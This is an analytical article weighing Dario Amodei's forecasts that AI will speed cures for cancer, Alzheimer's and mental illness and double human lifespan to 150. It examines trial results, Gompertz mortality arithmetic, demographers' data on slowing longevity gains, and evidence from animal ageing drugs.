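Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her a one in four chance of breast cancer by age 40. She recalls Amodei, her former mentor, warning her away from cancer-screening companies that made exaggerated claims. In her June 2026 Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she argues that AI does best where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Cancer data is finite, and nobody can experiment freely on patients.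 Slow Boring, a policy newsletter, reports a similar view from a writer who expects progress against cancer to continue at roughly the rate of the last 40 years.

Pierson is certain AI will contribute to a cure, but she does not expect one soon enough to bet her life on it. She also points out a conflict between speed and safety. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it temporarily blocked answers to most basic biology questions because it feared people would use the model to develop biological weapons. This made the new model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Amodei's essay, by contrast, assumes that virtual biologists will be free to work on nearly everything.

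Two months later, Amodei conceded part of the critics' case. In a post on X, quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that most people now find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, and that "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also spoke of "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine, and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. Three months after the post, he made his "relics of the past" promise to investors.

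Anthropic's main biological announcement between those two statements was the enzyme system that Claude found in September, which is still a long way from a treatment. The more impressive cancer news that August was about a Moderna vaccine. Its developers used machine learning to make it, but Transformer notes that its first trials began before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence for what the newer models can do.

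### Alzheimer's disease

Amodei is optimistic about Alzheimer's partly because he thinks working out its biology is exactly the type of problem better measurement could solve. Researchers know the disease is related to beta-amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains, but they understand it poorly and the details seem very complex. Once they understand it, he thinks, fairly simple interventions might prevent the disease.

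Researchers have already tried the obvious intervention, removing the amyloid. In the main trial of lecanemab, a drug the FDA approved in 2023, about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's received either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on the drug declined 27% more slowly, but the difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Amyloid evidently matters, but clearing it from people who already have symptoms doesn't help them much.

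Treating people earlier might work better, because amyloid builds up for 15 years or more before symptoms appear. The A4 trial tested solanezumab in older people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. After about four and a half years, those on the drug had declined as much as those on placebo. But solanezumab does not clear existing clumps, so a stronger drug could still succeed. A 2025 study of families whose genes make early Alzheimer's almost certain gave a hint of this. Among 22 people who had taken an amyloid-clearing drug for eight years on average, the risk of developing symptoms appeared to be about half what researchers would otherwise expect, though with so few people the result could be chance.

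Those eight years are a serious problem for Amodei's timetable. Even if AI identified the cause of Alzheimer's on its first day, showing that a drug prevents the disease could take most of the forecast period. A good surrogate endpoint would shorten the trials, but relying on one has already gone wrong in Alzheimer's. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it reduced amyloid, although the evidence that it helped patients was conflicting. Its maker abandoned the drug less than three years later.

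Alzheimer's research may have lacked more than better measurement. Javorsky mentions the "amyloid mafia", critics' name for researchers who they say steered money and attention towards amyloid and away from rival ideas for decades. If the critics are right, this fits Amodei's view that discoveries often come late because the scientific community fails to support promising directions. Millions of virtual biologists could pursue the neglected ideas at once, but they would start from a literature that the same researchers shaped, and they would still need people to fund the trials.

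Amodei doubts that medicine can reverse the damage Alzheimer's has already done, and he is probably right. Even if doctors could replace dead neurons, the new ones would not restore the connections that held a patient's memories. So if his forecast comes true, the people who benefit will mainly be those who are not yet ill.

### Mental illness

Amodei guesses that human researchers alone would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years, and that AI could therefore do it in 5 to 10. He sees four routes. Molecular biology and genetics could produce new drugs. Finer instruments could record and control individual neurons in a living brain. Computational neuroscience could explain what goes wrong in conditions such as psychosis. And AI could improve behavioural treatment, for example as a coach that studies how a person deals with others and helps them improve.

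One recent drug success fits Amodei's theory of overdue discoveries well. In the 1990s, researchers testing the drug xanomeline on Alzheimer's patients noticed that it reduced psychotic symptoms but caused side effects in the gut. Much later, a company combined it with an old drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain. The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in September 2024, a few weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. A cleverer search might have found the pairing years earlier. But the combination treats the symptoms of schizophrenia and does not cure it.

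Cures for mental illness are harder because psychiatrists mostly do not know the causes. They diagnose by symptoms, and the categories can be very loose. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine listed symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. They may not have the same disease. A drug that cured one of them could look mediocre in a trial that included patients like both of them. Trials might improve quickly if AI could sort patients by what is wrong in their brains, but someone would first have to find out what that is.

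Amodei bases much of his hope for treating mental illness on similarities between brains and artificial neural networks. Both consist of many simple units that together learn to do complicated things, and artificial networks are far easier to experiment on. He mentions a mechanism that researchers first found in AI systems and then in the brains of mice. This is a good reason to expect AI to help explain how brains compute. It is less clear that AI will explain depression, because depression also involves hormones, sleep and life circumstances, and no artificial network is known to have it.

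The AI coach could arrive soonest, since it needs no new biology. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from getting attention. Trials like this take weeks instead of years, so treatments for mental illness can be tested faster than treatments for Alzheimer's. But before calling a treatment a cure, researchers would have to follow patients long enough to see whether the illness came back.

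Amodei also expects embryo screening to prevent most mental illness, but genes only partly determine who becomes ill. When one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other develops it less than half the time, although they have nearly the same DNA. Screening could therefore lower the risk for future children, but parents still wouldn't know which embryo would become ill, and it wouldn't help anyone already born.

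Amodei is least sure about conditions that seem to come from the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. Psychopaths may have some brain regions that are smaller or less developed, and probably always have. He wonders whether a drug or some other method could return an adult brain to an earlier, more flexible state in which doctors could reshape it. He is very uncertain whether this is possible, though his instinct is to be optimistic. Such a treatment would also have to preserve the memories, skills and attachments the patient had formed since childhood.

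## Could the human lifespan double to 150?

Amodei's most radical health forecast is that people will live twice as long. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, so he considers another doubling to 150 "on trend" for a compressed 21st century. Life expectancy is the average age at death that current death rates imply, while maximum lifespan is the longest anyone lives. The record is 122, set by Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997.

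Amodei also writes that some drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% with few ill effects, and that some turtles live 200 years. He concludes that humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit. He guesses that researchers mainly need reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurable signs in the body that would quickly show whether a treatment works. He suggests that once people live to 150, medicine might reach "escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's lives each year, though he doesn't promise that this is biologically possible.

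Amodei admits that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, mostly of children, which is how medicine raised life expectancy in the last century. He trusts the trend anyway, because he thinks any smooth trend in something complex is the sum of very different contributions. His caveat that a doubling may be hard to confirm within the 5 to 10 years understates the difficulty, because anyone who turns 150 within ten years must already be at least 140. At most, researchers could observe a steep fall in death rates by the deadline.

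### What Amodei said at Davos

Amodei repeated the forecast on 23 January 2025, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), he guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, but repeated his essay's warning that the physical world, laws and clinical trials would slow the benefits. He called his estimate "not a very exact science".

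Amodei thought it "not at all crazy" that human biologists might double the lifespan in 100 years. He argued that AI might compress those 100 years into 5 or 10, "if we really get this AI stuff right". While describing Anthropic's first step towards this "grand vision", an AI assistant for office work, he supposed that the enabling technologies were two or three years away. If they were, the doubling would come between 2032 and 2038.

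Headlines left out most of Amodei's conditions. The clearest case is Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade*, although the article quotes his hedge. TechSpot said that a doubling would not happen before the end of 2030, which counts the years from the day Amodei spoke. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* also omitted the conditions from its headline, but the article explained both steps and mentioned the trials.

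The coverage made Amodei sound more certain than he was. But even with the hedges, his first step is doubtful.

### Why the last doubling is hard to repeat

Life expectancy rose from 40 to 75 in a century, a gain of 35 years. Another 35 would bring it to 110. To reach 150, it would have to rise by 75 years in the next century, more than twice the previous gain. Amodei's trend continues only if life expectancy grows by a constant percentage, and he gives no reason why it should.

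S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, also explains in the interview *Longevity, Aging, and Life Expectancy* that most of the past rise came from saving the young, and "that can only happen once". Rich countries have few early deaths left to prevent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people die at birth and the other 80 die at 70. The average lifespan is 56. Saving the 20 babies raises it to 70, a gain of 14 years. If doctors then cure 20 of the 70-year-olds, who live another ten years before something else kills them, the average rises by only two years.

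Olshansky estimates that a cure for cancer would add about 3.5 years to life expectancy, and a cure for cardiovascular disease 4 to 4.5 years. Preventing every death before the age of 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years in the populations he has studied, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. So even if Amodei is right that cancer deaths could fall by 95%, that would add little more than three of the 75 years needed to reach 150.

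The reason is that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age, a pattern the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. In rich countries, the risk doubles about every 8 years, so a 78-year-old is roughly twice as likely to die in the coming year as a 70-year-old. If medicine halved the risk at every adult age, everyone would have the risk of a person 8 years younger, and people would live about 8 years longer. Gaining another 8 years would require halving the risk again.

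| Cut in death risk at every adult age | Years added |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 |
| 10-fold | 27 |
| 100-fold | 53 |
| 660-fold | 75 |

Adding 75 years takes about 9.4 halvings of the risk of death, or a cut of roughly 660-fold. If the risk rises by about 10% with each year of age, as the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey (2004) has it in *Escape Velocity*, the cut would have to be nearly 1,300-fold. A cut of about 40-fold might be enough if the risk stops rising at extreme ages. It seems to level off at around 50% a year among Italians over 105, though demographers disagree about this. But heart disease and cancer together cause only about two-fifths of American deaths, so curing both would cut the risk by less than half.

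Slowing ageing itself would be far more effective. To reach 150, a 30-year-old who would otherwise die at 75 would have to stretch the remaining 45 years to 120 by ageing at three-eighths of the normal speed. That is still a huge change, and the later treatment starts, the more it would have to slow ageing. A 60-year-old who would otherwise live to 82 would have to age at about a quarter of the normal speed.

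### The slowdown since 1990

Olshansky predicted in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed about 85. He and three colleagues published a test of that prediction in *Nature Aging* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years in life expectancy per calendar year, about the pace of the 20th century. They looked for it in death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States.

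Only Hong Kong in the 1990s and South Korea in the 2010s kept up the pace. In the 2010s, life expectancy rose by less than 0.2 years annually in eight of the ten populations. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. At that rate, it would rise by about 22 years in a century.

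The Lifespan.io article *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives more of the paper's figures. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places can expect to reach 100. Men's death rates would have to fall by 9.5% at every age to raise their life expectancy from 82 to 83. Women's death rates would have to fall by 20.3% at every age to raise theirs from 88 to 89. The 8-year rule implies a fall of about 8% for either sex, so it may understate how hard the task is.

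Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that if Japanese women's life expectancy kept rising at the radical pace until it reached 110, about 6% of them would live to 150, the average lifespan in Amodei's forecast. Olshansky told Scientific American (*Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*) that he had hoped readers would decide for themselves that the 6% result was ridiculous.

A few months before the Davos panel, Olshansky had complained to Gizmodo about people "telling people they're all gonna live to 100 or 120 or 150". He has promoted research on ageing for years, but he objects to the numbers. He says any figure above 122 is "made up", because nobody knows how much a treatment for ageing would lengthen life.

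Other demographers also see a slowdown. Life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) forecasts a pace 37% to 52% slower for later generations. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the gain would be only 0.32 years per birth year. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) is more hopeful, noting that many experts in the 1960s thought progress was nearly over, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease revived it. Those advances are the sort of new contribution Amodei has in mind, but they maintained the earlier pace of gains without doubling it.

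### Can anyone slow ageing?

These data come from people whose ageing had not been slowed, so they cannot rule out a treatment that would slow it. Olshansky accepts this and calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". De Grey thinks the paper's data are sound but objects to its title, which calls radical life extension implausible. He says the authors give no basis for ruling out a breakthrough.

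The biologist Steven Austad calls the paper compelling about the past. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, and he says the paper "changes nothing" about the bet. Both men agreed from the start that living to 150 would require a breakthrough in slowing ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Austad is one of the field's best-known optimists, but he needs only one person to reach 150 by 2150 to win the bet.

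The best evidence that ageing can be slowed comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. The effects tend to shrink in more complex animals. Dwarf mice that lack growth hormone live about 50% longer than ordinary mice. People with Laron syndrome, whose bodies do not respond to the hormone, seem to get less cancer and diabetes but do not live unusually long.

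Amodei does not name the drugs behind his rat figure, and most of the careful experiments use mice. The best-established drug is rapamycin, which transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems. In 2009, an American testing programme that repeats each experiment at three laboratories reported that rapamycin extended the maximum lifespan of mice by 9% to 14%, even when treatment began well into middle age. Combining rapamycin with other drugs works better. Adding the diabetes drug acarbose lengthened median lifespan by around 30%, and in 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing got a similar result with trametinib, a cancer drug.

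The lower end of Amodei's range is realistic for mice, but 50% is well above what these drugs achieve. In a 1988 Hungarian experiment, rats given the Parkinson's drug deprenyl reportedly lived about a third longer. Later studies mostly found smaller gains, and some found none.

Nobody knows how much of this would carry over to people. A 30% gain is about nine months for a mouse and more than 20 years for a human. De Grey, an optimist about extending life, argued in 2004 that eating less, which lengthens life in many species, probably adds about the same amount of time in long-lived animals as in short-lived ones. If that also holds for drugs that imitate its effects, people might gain only months. In two long American studies of rhesus monkeys, those on restricted diets lived longer in Wisconsin but not at the National Institute on Aging.

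De Grey therefore wants to repair the damage that builds up in cells, and hopes doctors could repeat the repairs as people age. His 2004 milestone was to triple the remaining life of mice already two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan. The drug combinations fall far short of that. The human brain may be especially hard to repair because it makes few new neurons.

The turtles Amodei cites show that an animal's body can last 200 years. Bowhead whales are a better example, because they are mammals and some live just as long. *Playing the Long Game Towards Radical Life Extension* describes research on naked mole rats, small mammals whose risk of death barely rises with age. These animals are a good argument against a universal limit on lifespan. But they evolved their long lives over millions of years, through changes to many genes, and researchers would have to achieve something similar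 in adults who are already ageing.

### Measuring ageing without waiting

Any treatment for ageing eventually has to pass a test in long-lived animals or people. Kimmel, the head of NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespans at scale. Rhesus monkeys can live for 40 years, and the Wisconsin study began in 1989.

Amodei recognizes this problem, so he puts biomarkers first. He wants them to be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. For example, grey hair tracks age quite well, but dyeing it doesn't extend anyone's life.

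The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age or speed of ageing from chemical marks on DNA. Some predict fairly well who will die sooner. But researchers built them from data on people who aged without treatment, and a drug could change the marks without changing what makes people frail. AI could probably find better clocks in the same data, but they would have the same uncertainty.

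A trial called CALERIE shows that ageing clocks can disagree. Its researchers asked about 220 healthy adults either to cut their calories by a quarter for two years or to eat as usual. The first group managed a cut of about 12%. One clock indicated that this group was ageing 2% to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no clear effect. The volunteers were between 21 and 50 when they joined, so researchers will have to wait decades to learn from their deaths which clock was right.
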